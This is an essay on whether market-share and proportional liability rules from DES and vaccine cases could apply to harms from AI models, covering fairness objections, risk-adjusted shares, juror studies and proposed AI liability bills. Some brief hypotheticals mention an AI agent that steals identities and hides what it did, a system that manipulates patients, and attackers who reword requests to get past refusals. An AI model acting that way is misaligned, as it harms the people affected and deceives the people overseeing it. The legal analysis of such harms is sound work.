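George Priest, a legal scholar at Yale, makes a broader objection in *The Deep Contradiction Between Product Liability and Market Share Liability*. He argues that the two allocate losses so differently that they almost contradict each other. Product liability dominates modern law and covers many products and services for which nobody has considered market-share liability. Priest therefore doubts that market shares can help achieve the general aim of making producers internalise costs, and thinks they could complement product liability only in very narrow circumstances, if at all.

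It is hard to dispute that market-share liability has a small reach. According to Noah (2026), in *"Market Shift Liability" for Generic Drugs*, the doctrine had its heyday in the 1980s and has since faded. But its rarity does not show that it fails in the cases for which courts created it. Priest's argument supports limiting the doctrine to harms that nobody can trace, which ordinary product liability does not reach, more than it supports rejecting the doctrine altogether.

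Priest and Mungan both presented their work at the *Market Share Liability Research Roundtable* (2024) in Chicago, run by George Mason University's Law & Economics Center. The centre offered up to $12,000 for each paper. In its call for papers, it asked what economic basis, "if any", the doctrine had. It set conditions on deadlines and publication but did not require authors to reach a particular conclusion.

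### Two ways to discourage useful products

Fischer (1981), in *Products Liability*, describes over-deterrence as discouraging useful activity along with harmful conduct. He imagines a railway company that carelessly fails to fit a whistle to a locomotive. Lightning then strikes a tree, which falls and injures someone. Making the company pay would give it a reason to fit whistles and would compensate the victim. But a company liable for that injury could be liable for any injury anywhere, and few people would want to run railways. In Fischer's account, the requirement to prove causation limits liability, and market-share liability weakens that limit whenever a firm pays for more harm than it caused.

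Excess liability usually affects how much firms do more than how carefully they do it. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a car maker held strictly liable for accidents caused by bad roads. Better cars would not prevent those accidents, so the company might make fewer cars. A negligence rule would not have this effect unless courts misjudged what due care required.

Market shares can produce this excess by charging a firm twice. The firm pays in full for the harm that courts trace to it, plus its market share of the untraceable harm that its rivals caused. Suppose firm A keeps detailed logs, so investigators trace all five of its break-ins, while the five caused by B and C remain untraceable. A owes $500 million for its own incidents and half of the other $500 million, a total of $750 million. B and C together owe $250 million, half of the harm they caused. If A kept no logs, all ten break-ins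 would be untraceable and its bill would fall to $500 million, so the rule would reward it for destroying evidence.

Shavell's rule avoids the double charge because it bases a firm's share of liability on the share of untraceable accidents it caused, and A caused none of them. A right of exculpation would also protect A if the court accepted A's logs as proof.

A firm can also be overdeterred when it pays for all of a product's harms but receives only a small part of its benefits. Suppose a free program for finding security flaws is worth $300 million a year to society but brings its developer only $50 million, and criminals use it to cause $100 million of damage a year. If the developer had to pay for that damage, it would withdraw the program, and society would lose a net $200 million a year. Better estimates of causation would not help, because the developer would already be paying for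 only the harm its program does.

Judges have worried about this effect with vaccines, which also protect people who do not pay for them. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, describes *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories*, in which parents blamed a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus for their daughter's brain damage but could not identify its maker. In 1989, New Jersey's highest court refused to hold the manufacturers collectively liable. It feared that liability would threaten the supply of needed drugs and the development of safer vaccines, and noted that a federal scheme already compensated injured children. The dissenting judge replied that these fears would be the same if the maker were known. They are therefore reasons to limit product liability for vaccines in general.

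There is limited evidence on how strong the effect is. In *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, Rose-Ackerman describes research on liability and innovation as inconclusive and warns against relying on anecdotes. She points out that only about one in ten medical malpractice injuries leads to a lawsuit, which casts doubt on the claim that frivolous suits have made doctors too cautious. If people harmed by AI sue as rarely, developers could pay too little overall even under a rule that overcharges them in cases that reach court.

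### Precautions that firms could take together

Defenders of shared liability answer the dilution problem by arguing that liability for the whole industry may encourage firms to act together on safety. Rostron argues that when firms make essentially the same product, each benefits from the others' safety improvements, so none has enough reason to pay for research alone. Naomi Sheiner, whose student article on DES inspired the California court's rule, suggested that drug makers might set up better systems for reporting adverse reactions.

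In the example of the three AI firms, A would not spend $150 million on screening to save itself $125 million. But the screening would save the three firms $250 million in total, which gives B and C a reason to contribute. If A paid $90 million, B $40 million and C $20 million, each would gain at least $30 million.

Such an agreement could be hard to reach. B and C would be paying to improve a competitor's product, and each would do better if the others paid instead. They might more readily fund something they could all use, such as a shared list of customers caught planning attacks. A few large AI developers should find it easier to agree than 200 DES makers would have, although competition law limits what rivals may arrange. The firms must also expect to bear the whole loss between them, because if victims rarely sue or some developers are out of the court's reach, the joint saving shrinks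 and may no longer cover the cost.

### Adjusting the shares for risk

In his main reply to the critics, Rostron argues that courts should correct market shares rather than abandon them. Courts have usually refused to apply market-share liability unless the products are "fungible", a word he says they use in several senses. It can mean that products can replace one another, that people cannot tell them apart, or that they are equally dangerous. Only equal danger is essential to the logic of market shares. DES itself came in pills and capsules of various colours and doses, and courts could account for the different doses by counting milligrams instead of pills.

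Judges have applied this condition inconsistently. One court was willing to use market shares for a petrol additive that made up 2 to 15 per cent of the fuel, while another refused to use them for petrol containing up to 5 per cent benzene. Rostron lists five products besides DES to which courts had applied the doctrine: mineral spirits, the petrol additive, the combined vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. He proposes calling the wider principle "proportional share liability", with market share as only one possible measure. In the terms used above, this principle is proportional liability applied to cases where the source is unknown.

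He describes three sources of better figures. One is firms' own safety data, which could have been used in *Shackil*, where the manufacturers recorded how often their vaccines caused brain inflammation. Eli Lilly claimed that its version was much safer, and an appeal judge proposed reducing its share in proportion to any lower rate it could prove. The state's highest court reversed the decision without seriously considering that adjustment.

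Rostron would rely on experts to assess the risk of asbestos brake pads. The pads contained between 40 and 60 per cent asbestos by weight, and a California court treated them as similar enough for liability to be based on market share. Rostron objects that a company selling pads with 60 per cent asbestos should pay more than a company with the same sales whose pads contained 40 per cent. Experts might also need to consider where the fibres came from and what held them together.

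Rostron's third source is harm that investigators have traced. Rifles and shotguns made up more than half of American gun sales but less than a quarter of the guns that federal officials traced for the police, who can request a trace only in a criminal investigation. Rostron would use each manufacturer's share of traced guns to divide liability for guns that the police never recover. Critics object that police may choose to trace unusual or controversial weapons. He answers that many cities trace every crime gun they find, and that a reasonable estimate is enough. The courts he describes did not accept his approach. He had represented gun-violence plaintiffs in several of the cases he discusses.

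The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, found risk-adjusted shares attractive in theory but too expensive to administer. Rostron also acknowledges that courts generally require proof of wrongdoing against every firm that might have caused the injury. The presence of one careful developer could therefore defeat a claim against a group of careless ones, unless the claimant could show that the careful developer's model was not involved.

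### What courts would need to know about AI models

A risk-adjusted share for an AI developer would combine how much people use its model with how much harm each use is likely to do. Evaluation scores are one possible measure of the likely harm per use. In the following invented case, testers ask three models to help with the same set of break-ins and record how often each one complies.

| Firm | Market share | Harmful requests completed | Share × completion rate | Risk-adjusted share |
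|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 1.0 | 26% |
| B | 30% | 4% | 1.2 | 32% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 1.6 | 42% |

The adjustment reverses the order of the firms, but it assumes that attackers choose among the models in the same proportions as everyone else. Attackers are likely to prefer the most compliant model, in which case C's adjusted share is still too low. A completion rate also doesn't measure the size of the resulting losses.

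Test scores can be misleading, as they have been for cigarettes. Rostron notes that American regulators have measured tar and nicotine with a standard smoking machine since 1968. Smokers who switch to brands with low scores puff harder or cover the ventilation holes with their fingers, so the brands differ much less in real use than in the test. Similarly, if an AI model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can reword it or divide it into harmless-looking parts. Evaluators would have to imitate that persistence and keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

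Counts of traced incidents avoid some of these problems because they reflect what attackers used. But tracing is easier for guns than for AI, because guns carry their maker's name and a serial number, whereas malicious code may contain no sign of the model that wrote it. The traced cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose two developers each cause ten break-ins, and investigators trace eight to the first, which keeps good logs, and two to the second. A court that divided the untraced losses in the same proportion would assign 80 per cent of them to the first developer, although it caused only two of the ten untraced break-ins. To correct the error, the court would need an independent estimate of how often investigators trace each developer's incidents.

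Even an imperfect adjustment could restore some of the lost incentive. If a court recognised only half of firm A's improvement, it would estimate that A caused 3.75 break-ins a year instead of the true 2.5. A's share would fall from 50 to about 43 per cent, and its saving would rise from $125 million to $179 million, so the $150 million screening system would be worth buying.

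## Whether it is fair to charge a firm for harm it may not have caused

A rule can give firms good incentives and still make one of them pay for an injury it did not cause. If five companies each pay $20,000 towards the father's $100,000 loss because any of their models could have cloned his daughter's voice, four of them are paying for a recording that a competitor's model produced. Many judges would object to that even if it reduced the number of scams.

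### The objection from corrective justice

The objection rests on what philosophers call corrective justice, the idea that someone who wrongfully harms another person must repair that harm. On this view, a tort claim is between the party that did the harm and the party that suffered it, and causation connects them. Without that connection, a court has no more reason to take money from this defendant than from anyone else who behaved badly. A company with 10 per cent of the market is 90 per cent likely to have had no part in a given injury, so a court applying the ordinary standard of proof would conclude that the company did not cause it.

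In *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability*, the Chicago lawyers Zitzer and Ginsberg (1991) object that the doctrine replaces the fact of causation with "probable causation", by which they mean a purely statistical chance that the defendant caused the harm. California's judges had argued that negligent companies should bear the cost of an injury rather than an innocent victim. Zitzer and Ginsberg quote the legal scholar Glen Robinson's reply that even if the law favours compensating victims, it does not follow that it favours making a particular defendant pay. Sympathy for the father would justify compensating him from a public fund as readily as charging five AI companies.

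In *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990), the Supreme Court of Illinois stated the objection more fully than any other court has. Sandra Smith had developed vaginal cancer, which she blamed on the DES her mother took in 1953. The clinic's pharmacy had recorded the drug only as "Tab 98", and the person who bought its supplies had died. According to the defendants, 81 companies had sold tablets of that strength at the time, and Smith had not sued 63 of them. Eight defendants remained when the case reached the state supreme court.

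The judges held that creating a risk or breaching a duty is not enough for liability. A drug maker owes a duty to the people who take its own product, and the judges thought market-share liability would inevitably make some companies pay that were "wholly innocent of wrongdoing towards the particular plaintiff". In their view, it would also make each manufacturer an insurer of its competitors' products. Like California's judges, they distinguished *Summers v. Tice* because the two hunters in that case were both in court, and they added that both had been careless towards the victim.

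In *Senn v. Merrell-Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1988), the Supreme Court of Oregon declined to hold two companies liable even though every possible culprit was in court. Mandy Senn was five months old when she received a vaccine that, her guardian alleged, left her severely disabled. State records showed that only the two companies could have made it, and her guardian asked the court to follow *Summers* and hold both liable. The judges based their refusal partly on a 1924 case in which two police officers fired at a fleeing robber and a bullet killed a streetcar passenger. Neither officer was liable because nobody could show which of them had fired the bullet.

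The Oregon court in *Senn* did not decide whether market-share liability would be acceptable, but its opinion raised a hard question for defenders of the doctrine. Most courts accept the *Summers* rule when there are a few defendants and reject it when there are many. The Oregon judges found no rigorous explanation for why the number should matter when the defendants' conduct and the victim's difficulty are the same. They also left open whether a company's share of supply could prove causation by itself. One of the two makers had supplied 73 per cent of the state's vaccine in the preceding 22 months. If that share were enough to prove causation, that maker would owe all the damages and its competitor none, even though the competitor had supplied more than a quarter of the vaccine.

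Both courts said that such a change might be a matter for the legislature, so part of their objection was to judges making it. That part would not apply to a statute that gave AI companies advance notice that they would share certain losses. But the objection that innocent companies would pay would still apply.

### Treating the risk as the wrong

One reply is that a company wrongs people by exposing them to an unreasonable risk, whether or not harm follows. Suppose both hunters in *Summers* were equally careless and only one happened to hit the victim. It seems arbitrary that chance should decide which of them pays. Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* cites two writers who develop this argument. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron says that holding people liable only when harm occurs is like a lottery, which may be fair but is no fairer than charging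 them for the risks they create. The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder argues that corrective justice itself supports liability for increasing a risk, even if nobody is hurt.

Taken literally, this would let everyone exposed to a risk sue. If a drug injures one user in 10,000, up to 10,000 people could claim, and the injured user would receive no more than the healthy ones. Geistfeld explains that a court can avoid both problems by allowing a claim only when the injury occurs. The injured user then sues, and a maker with 10 per cent of the market owes 10 per cent of her loss. In the case of voice cloning, the rule would compensate people who lost money to a fraudulent call and exclude the millions who might have received one.

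Geistfeld doubts that judges see exposure to risk as the wrong that tort law addresses. If they did, a DES claimant could prove her case against each maker by the ordinary standard, since she could easily show that it had created a 10 per cent chance of causing her injury, and market-share liability would have been uncontroversial. In fact, no more than 20 American jurisdictions had decided whether to accept it by 2005, and nine of them had rejected it. This is evidence about what judges accept, which may not be what fairness requires. But it suggests that judges would have to change what tort law protects in order to adopt the risk view, while the objectors are defending existing law.

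It is also unclear whether the other companies put this victim at risk at all. Before the call, all five voice companies had made it more likely that someone would defraud the father. But the scammer used one model, and the other four companies played no part in what happened to him. The 20 per cent attached to each company reflects the court's uncertainty about whose model was used, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks a company must have done something to the victim to be liable. New York's rule is even harder to defend on this ground, because a company cannot escape liability by proving that it did not cause the harm.

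A related defence, which Geistfeld attributes to Arthur Ripstein and Benjamin Zipursky, is that a DES maker cannot reasonably concede that it harmed some members of a large group while denying in each case that it harmed anyone. Charging it a share of every claim should keep its total bill close to the harm it did. The Supreme Court of Illinois called that assumption "purely illusory" for DES, because most makers were absent and few sales records survived. A Los Angeles judge who had spent over four weeks trying to work out the market shares concluded that the data did not exist.

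For AI, the argument from many victims is much stronger for frequent harms than for rare ones. If scammers use five companies' models equally often to defraud 1,000 families of $100,000 each, every company pays $20 million, which is the loss from the 200 frauds its own model made possible. But if an attacker uses one of the five models in a single attack that costs $1 billion, the other four companies each pay $200 million for an attack that did not involve their models, and there may never be enough similar attacks for the payments to even out. Shavell's reasoning about expected liability, unlike the argument from many victims, would apply equally to both cases.

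### Proving causation against a group

Geistfeld defends share-based liability without redefining the wrong. The claimant still seeks compensation for an injury and must prove causation by the ordinary standard, but she proves it against the defendants as a group. He calls this evidential grouping.

He argues that courts already reason this way when several wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming another. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. If a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver then fails to press them, each can say that acting properly would have made no difference. Courts hold both liable in such cases because otherwise the victim would recover nothing from people who together had plainly injured him.

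Geistfeld draws a principle from these cases that applies when a claimant proves three things: each defendant may have wrongfully caused the harm, at least one of them did, and each would be liable if it turned out to be the cause. No defendant can then escape liability by arguing that the others probably did it, if the same argument would free every one of them. Accepting all those arguments would mean that nobody caused the injury, which contradicts what the claimant has proved. A defendant can still escape liability by showing that it did nothing wrong or could not have been the cause.

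The principle explains a feature of the *Summers* rule that its supporters had not. If there were three hunters instead of two, each could prove that one of the others was probably responsible, since the odds would be two to one, and all three would escape liability. Treating the hunters as a group rules out that defence. It also answers the Oregon judges' question, because the number of defendants does not matter as long as the group as a whole probably caused the harm.

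Geistfeld then limits what each member owes. Suppose a claimant with a $100,000 loss sues six drug makers, each with a tenth of the market. There is a 60 per cent chance that one of them caused her injury, so she has proved her case against the group. If they had to cover the whole loss, each would pay about $16,700. But a maker is not responsible for what the others sold, and it belongs to the group only because of the risk it created. Geistfeld therefore caps each maker's liability at $10,000, and the claimant receives $60,000. He rejects Wisconsin's rule, under which one maker may owe the full amount.

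The argument is strongest for people who already accept the result in *Summers*. The Supreme Court of Oregon did not accept it, and a judge who refuses to hold either of two hunters liable can consistently refuse to hold any of six drug makers liable. Grouping the makers also brings back the sharp threshold that Shavell criticised. A claimant who can sue only five of them gets nothing, because that group is exactly 50 per cent likely to have injured her. Adding the sixth raises her award to $60,000.

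A critic can also reply that proof against a group is not proof against any member of it. Geistfeld accepts that some defendants will pay for harm they did not cause, but points out that the ordinary standard of proof has the same effect. It makes a defendant pay in full when the probability that it caused the harm is 50.1 per cent, which leaves a 49.9 per cent chance that the court is wrong. He thinks the law tries to give equal weight to mistakes that hurt deserving claimants and those that hurt blameless defendants.

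This comparison holds only in part. In an ordinary case the court believes it has found the right defendant, though it may be mistaken, whereas in the voice-cloning case it knows in advance that four of the five companies did not produce the recording. But each company pays $20,000 instead of $100,000, and the alternative is to leave a man uncompensated when he has proved that one of them wronged him. The fairness of the rule therefore depends largely on the cap, and making any one company liable for the whole $100,000 would be considerably harder to defend.

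### The company that took more care

The risk view and evidential grouping both require that every defendant acted wrongfully. Waldron and Schroeder's arguments concern people who behave carelessly, and without that limit every driver would owe something for every road accident. Geistfeld's third condition excludes any company that would not have been liable even if its product had done the harm.

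Under a negligence rule, an AI company that took due care would therefore owe nothing. Suppose that each of the five voice companies is 20 per cent likely to have produced the recording, and that one of them had properly checked that speakers consented to the cloning. There is an 80 per cent chance that one of the four careless companies produced it, so each owes $20,000 and the father receives $80,000. If three companies had been careful, there would be only a 40 per cent chance that one of the other two produced it, and his claim would fail.

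Care should also make a company's model less useful to scammers, which would strengthen the father's case against the careless companies. If the three careful companies were each 8 per cent likely to have caused the loss and the two careless ones 38 per cent each, he could recover $76,000. He would still bear the remaining $24,000, but a negligence rule never compensates people for harm that occurs despite due care. Geistfeld's principle is also less demanding than the practice Rostron described. It allows a claim if the careless companies together probably caused the loss, whereas under that practice one careful company in the market could defeat the whole claim.

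A strict product liability rule would be harsher on a careful company. The company might have better safeguards than its competitors and still sell a model that a court considers defective. It would then still share liability, and its extra care could reduce only the size of its share. Dividing liability by market share would not account for that care, but Geistfeld's principle bases each firm's liability on the wrongful risk it created, which need not match its sales.

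Klein's *Beyond DES* goes further, advising courts to keep the ordinary causation rules whenever the defendants' products carry different risks. He was writing about blood products, but his condition would exclude many AI cases from share-based liability, since competing models differ in which requests they refuse. Geistfeld's account is more permissive because it allows for unequal shares. Even so, a court that could not estimate how the risks differ would have little reason to consider it fair to use sales figures instead, since the most careful company could then pay the most.

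### What victims lose under each rule

The ordinary rule leaves the father and everyone in his position with nothing, so fairness to companies has to be weighed against fairness to victims. A share rule helps these victims only to the extent that they can recover money from the companies that make up the market.

When most of the possible culprits are out of reach, the missing share can be so large that a share rule does little for the victim. If the 81 companies that might have supplied Sandra Smith's mother had sold equal amounts, the eight defendants left in her case would have accounted for about a tenth of the supply. A rule of several liability would then have given her around 10 per cent of her damages, and Geistfeld's version would have given her nothing. The eight included Eli Lilly and Abbott Laboratories, so the group's true share may have been higher.

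The Supreme Court of Illinois also thought that market-share liability would treat victims unequally. A victim who knows which company injured her goes uncompensated if that company cannot pay, while one who does not know can collect from the whole industry. In the example from the first section, Firm E is bankrupt. A father who could prove that its model had cloned the voice would receive nothing, but under proportional liability a father who could not identify the model would receive $80,000.

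That contrast is less unfair than it looks, because victims who can identify the company also recover $80,000 on average. Four out of five find that it is solvent and collect $100,000, and the fifth collects nothing. The share rule spreads the loss from Firm E's bankruptcy across all the victims instead of leaving it with one in five. The rule could still tempt a victim who suspects Firm E not to look for proof. Florida's highest court dealt with that problem in 1990 by allowing market-share claims only from people who had made a diligent effort to identify the maker.

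### How lay people judge

Mock jurors, like judges, hesitate to hold a defendant liable on a statistic alone. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells showed that they are less willing to do so than on evidence such as a witness's identification, even when they think the defendant about equally likely to be responsible in both cases. For example, they are less willing to find a bus company liable when the evidence is that it owns 80 per cent of the buses on the road where a bus hit someone than when a witness who identifies the company's buses correctly four times out of five says the bus was the company's. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, examined possible reasons for this pattern, which psychologists call the Wells effect.

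Confusion about numbers might explain part of it. Hans's *Juries Judging Science* lists statistics and probability estimates among the scientific evidence that jurors find most challenging. But the participants in these experiments gave similar probabilities in both cases, so they seem to have understood the statistic and still thought it insufficient. The federal judge Richard Posner has suggested a sensible reason for caution. A claimant who offers only the proportion of buses may not have bothered to investigate, or may have discovered that the bus belonged to someone else. Jurors could suspect the same of an AI claimant who relied on market shares without asking the developers for their logs, though this reason would not apply if no logs existed.

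The Wells effect suggests that jurors would resist making a company pay for an entire loss just because it has 80 per cent of the market. It is weaker evidence about share-based liability, since a juror who refuses to charge that company for the whole loss might still charge it for 80 per cent. Jurors might also see a difference between being asked whether one of five companies caused the harm, as in evidential grouping, and being asked about each company separately.

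Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide blame for harm that involves generative AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each person two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. In the second, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a live calculator showed the result as they made a final division.

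Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They did so more often for the manuscript and the lost data, where the researchers had described the deployer as helping to cause the harm, than for the kidnapping and the diet.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of its share to someone other than the deployer. But participants might have scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. Allowing for that, the victim or the user received an extra share in 26 of 95 responses (27 per cent). The lower figure is the safer estimate of how often people shifted blame towards the victim or the user, because the higher one depends on the moral view that the deployer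 should answer for all of the AI's fault.

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the result they wanted. A third of the participants learned rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The others each learned one rule under which payments jump at a threshold, such as joint and several liability, where a deployer with even 1 per cent of the fault may have to pay the user's share too. No single jump rule produced a clear change, but when the results for all four were pooled, the proportion of findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The few participants who crossed a threshold usually gave a new factual reason or none. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award, after assuming that the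 deployer had told the user the manuscript would be safe.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability for careless deployers and users would help victims without much risk that jurors would find fault where there was none. Their experiment does not directly support sharing losses among AI developers, because participants never had to decide whether to charge a company whose model might have played no part. They always knew which system was involved and which company had deployed it. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together.

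Their answers still matter for a share rule, because jurors may divide the fault among the victim, the user and the developers before a court splits the developers' part. One participant gave the deployer 40 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript and the AI 15 per cent. When the AI was removed as an option, the same person gave the deployer only 30 per cent and put the rest on the author and the user. On a $100,000 loss with several liability, the deployer would owe $30,000, rather than the $55,000 it would owe if it took over the AI's share. If any of five equally likely developers could have made the system, each would owe $6,000 instead of $11,000.

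## The argument for other liability rules

Share-based liability helps only when a victim cannot show which firm's product caused the harm. Many scholars who write about AI liability worry more about cases in which the victim knows the developer but cannot prove that its carelessness caused the harm, or wins a judgment that the developer cannot pay, and they propose other rules for those cases. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single rule will suit every AI harm, and that some harms call for negligence and others for product liability, strict liability or new legislation. A competing rule may therefore work better than share-based liability for one kind of harm but be no help with another.

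### Negligence with easier proof of causation

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main source of liability for developers, partly because a court judging whether a release was careless can count the release's benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. Strict liability would drive the free security program described earlier off the market, even though the program does more good than harm. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care could keep offering it. Negligence also covers harm from a stolen model or one that a developer uses only internally, whereas product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes.

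Victims would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their loss, but Ramakrishnan argues that courts often ease this burden, especially when fault is clear. For example, a victim can rarely prove that she would have followed a warning she never received, so courts often presume that she would have.

The most generous version is the causal-link rule, which Judge Guido Calabresi set out in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Under Calabresi's rule, if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then happens, a jury may find that the act caused the harm.

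Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it would help someone attack a power grid, and investigators find that attackers used it to do so. Skipping the tests was careless because it made such attacks more likely. Under Calabresi's rule, a jury could find for the victims even without direct evidence that the tests would have led the developer to add a safeguard. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide fault and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of fault often makes up for weak evidence of causation.

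A claimant who benefits from this leniency can recover in full. Ramakrishnan's most striking example is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was missing, so a search might have achieved nothing. The appeal court still made the defendant pay full damages.

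Proportional liability would give such claimants less. Suppose 100 people each lose $100,000 after a developer skips its safety tests, and the tests would have prevented 30 of the losses, though nobody can tell which. Nobody recovers under the ordinary standard, but under proportional liability each victim receives $30,000 and the developer pays $3 million, the harm its carelessness caused. If juries applied the causal-link rule in every victim's favour, the developer would pay $10 million. The extra $7 million would distort its choices less than it would under strict liability, because the developer could avoid liability by taking reasonable care, as long as it could predict what a jury would consider reasonable.

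The causal-link rule does not help when no one knows which firm was involved. If all five voice-cloning companies failed to check that speakers had consented, each omission raised the chance of a fraud like the one the father suffered. Read literally, the rule would let a jury find that each company caused the loss, although only one model produced the recording. The patient in *Zuchowicz* had certainly taken the overdose, whereas the father cannot show that any particular company's model played a part in the call. When the source is unknown, Ramakrishnan's argument leads back to a share rule, because that is how courts relaxed proof in the DES cases he cites.

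Under a negligence rule, rival developers have no role in monitoring each other. A court reviews one developer's conduct, and only after someone has been harmed. Ramakrishnan does not think this is enough, because the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before a model is released, that its developer is looking for risks and reducing them.

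### Strict liability and punitive damages

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks negligence is too lenient on developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) explains that a court hearing a claim against a driver asks whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to similarly ask whether AI companies used established safety techniques. If the best available techniques are inadequate, a company could use all of them, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Weil would instead apply the strict liability that already covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

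He helped design a narrower rule for Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The developer would be liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct.

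Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of negligence. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise decide that releasing a particular model was careless, whatever safeguards it had. If Ramakrishnan is right, the two scholars disagree mainly about reasonable releases that still do harm. Weil would make the developer pay for that harm, while Ramakrishnan would let the victims bear it in return for the technology's wider benefits. He also thinks strict liability gives developers worse incentives when the possible loss exceeds everything they own.

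In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes to address losses of that size with punitive damages for near misses, meaning cases in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of catastrophe. His example is a system that recruits patients for a drug trial by manipulating them, some of whom suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover the patients' injuries, and punitive damages would charge the developer for the risk that a similar but more capable system might have deceived people on a much larger scale.

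According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, punitive damages should make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe costing $200 billion, a punitive award of $10 billion in each near miss would match the cost of the catastrophe. But if $10 billion is also the most that a developer and its insurers can pay in one case, awards in 20 near misses could not cover a catastrophe costing more than $200 billion. Weil acknowledges this limit. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the awards could cover a loss 1,000 times the largest collectible amount, but with ten they could cover only ten times that amount.

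Developers might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore base the award largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer pays most for the kinds of small harm whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would need to estimate that connection and the size of the larger risk, and neither looks easier to estimate than a firm's share of the market or of the risk.

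Under Weil's rule, one identified developer pays, and its victims can recover their whole loss if it has the money. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance, with insurers monitoring developers, because an insurer risks its own capital when it judges a developer to be safe. But strict liability does not help a victim who cannot identify the developer, and punitive damages depend even more on knowing whose model was involved. If a court could not tell which of five models had caused a near miss, it could not know which developer had run the largest risk. Splitting the punitive award equally among the five would punish four of them for another developer's model.

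### Liability along one supply chain

Two model bills that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 would spread liability more widely, but only among companies connected with the same AI model. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers the developers, distributors and deployers of a frontier model. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a hospital uses it to recommend drug doses. One of those doses causes a patient $1 million of harm. If a court found that the model was defective and that all three had contributed to the harm, the patient could collect the whole sum from any of them. The three would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed.

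This result is somewhat uncertain because one clause makes each company jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. A hospital could argue that the phrase means it owes only for its own contribution, which would turn joint liability into several liability.

Under the other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), victims would not need to prove a defect, but they could sue only frontier developers and only over very large harms. The threshold is at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, each would be liable for all of the harm. The hospital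 in the example above would owe nothing under this bill.

Companies in the same supply chain can monitor each other better than competitors can. A hospital that might have to pay for a developer's mistake can demand test results before it signs a contract, and the developer can restrict how the hospital uses the model. The product liability bill strengthens the developer's incentive to monitor by voiding contracts that would make customers cover the developer's liability.

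Neither bill would make a developer pay for harm caused by a competitor's model, so a victim would still have to show which model was responsible. The product liability bill could make that easier, because it would require frontier developers to keep logs and test results for six years. If a developer failed to produce its records, a court could infer that its model was defective, but the bill does not provide for a similar inference about whose model was involved. The father would probably gain nothing from the bill anyway, because both bills exclude tools that perform a single narrow task, as many voice-cloning programs do.

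Colorado has enacted a much narrower rule. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, regulates automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The statute creates no new right to sue, but when someone sues for unlawful discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between the system's developer and the company that used it according to each one's share. The developer is liable only if the company used the system in a way that the developer had intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

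Suppose a rejected tenant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the landlord and 30 per cent to the developer of the screening software. If the landlord is bankrupt, it is unclear whether the tenant receives $30,000 or the full amount. The section is headed "no joint and several liability", but its text says only that it does not create such liability beyond what existing law permits, so the answer depends on Colorado's other laws. In either case this is not share-based liability as defined earlier, because the tenant knows which software the landlord used, and the percentages measure fault rather than sales or the probability of causation.

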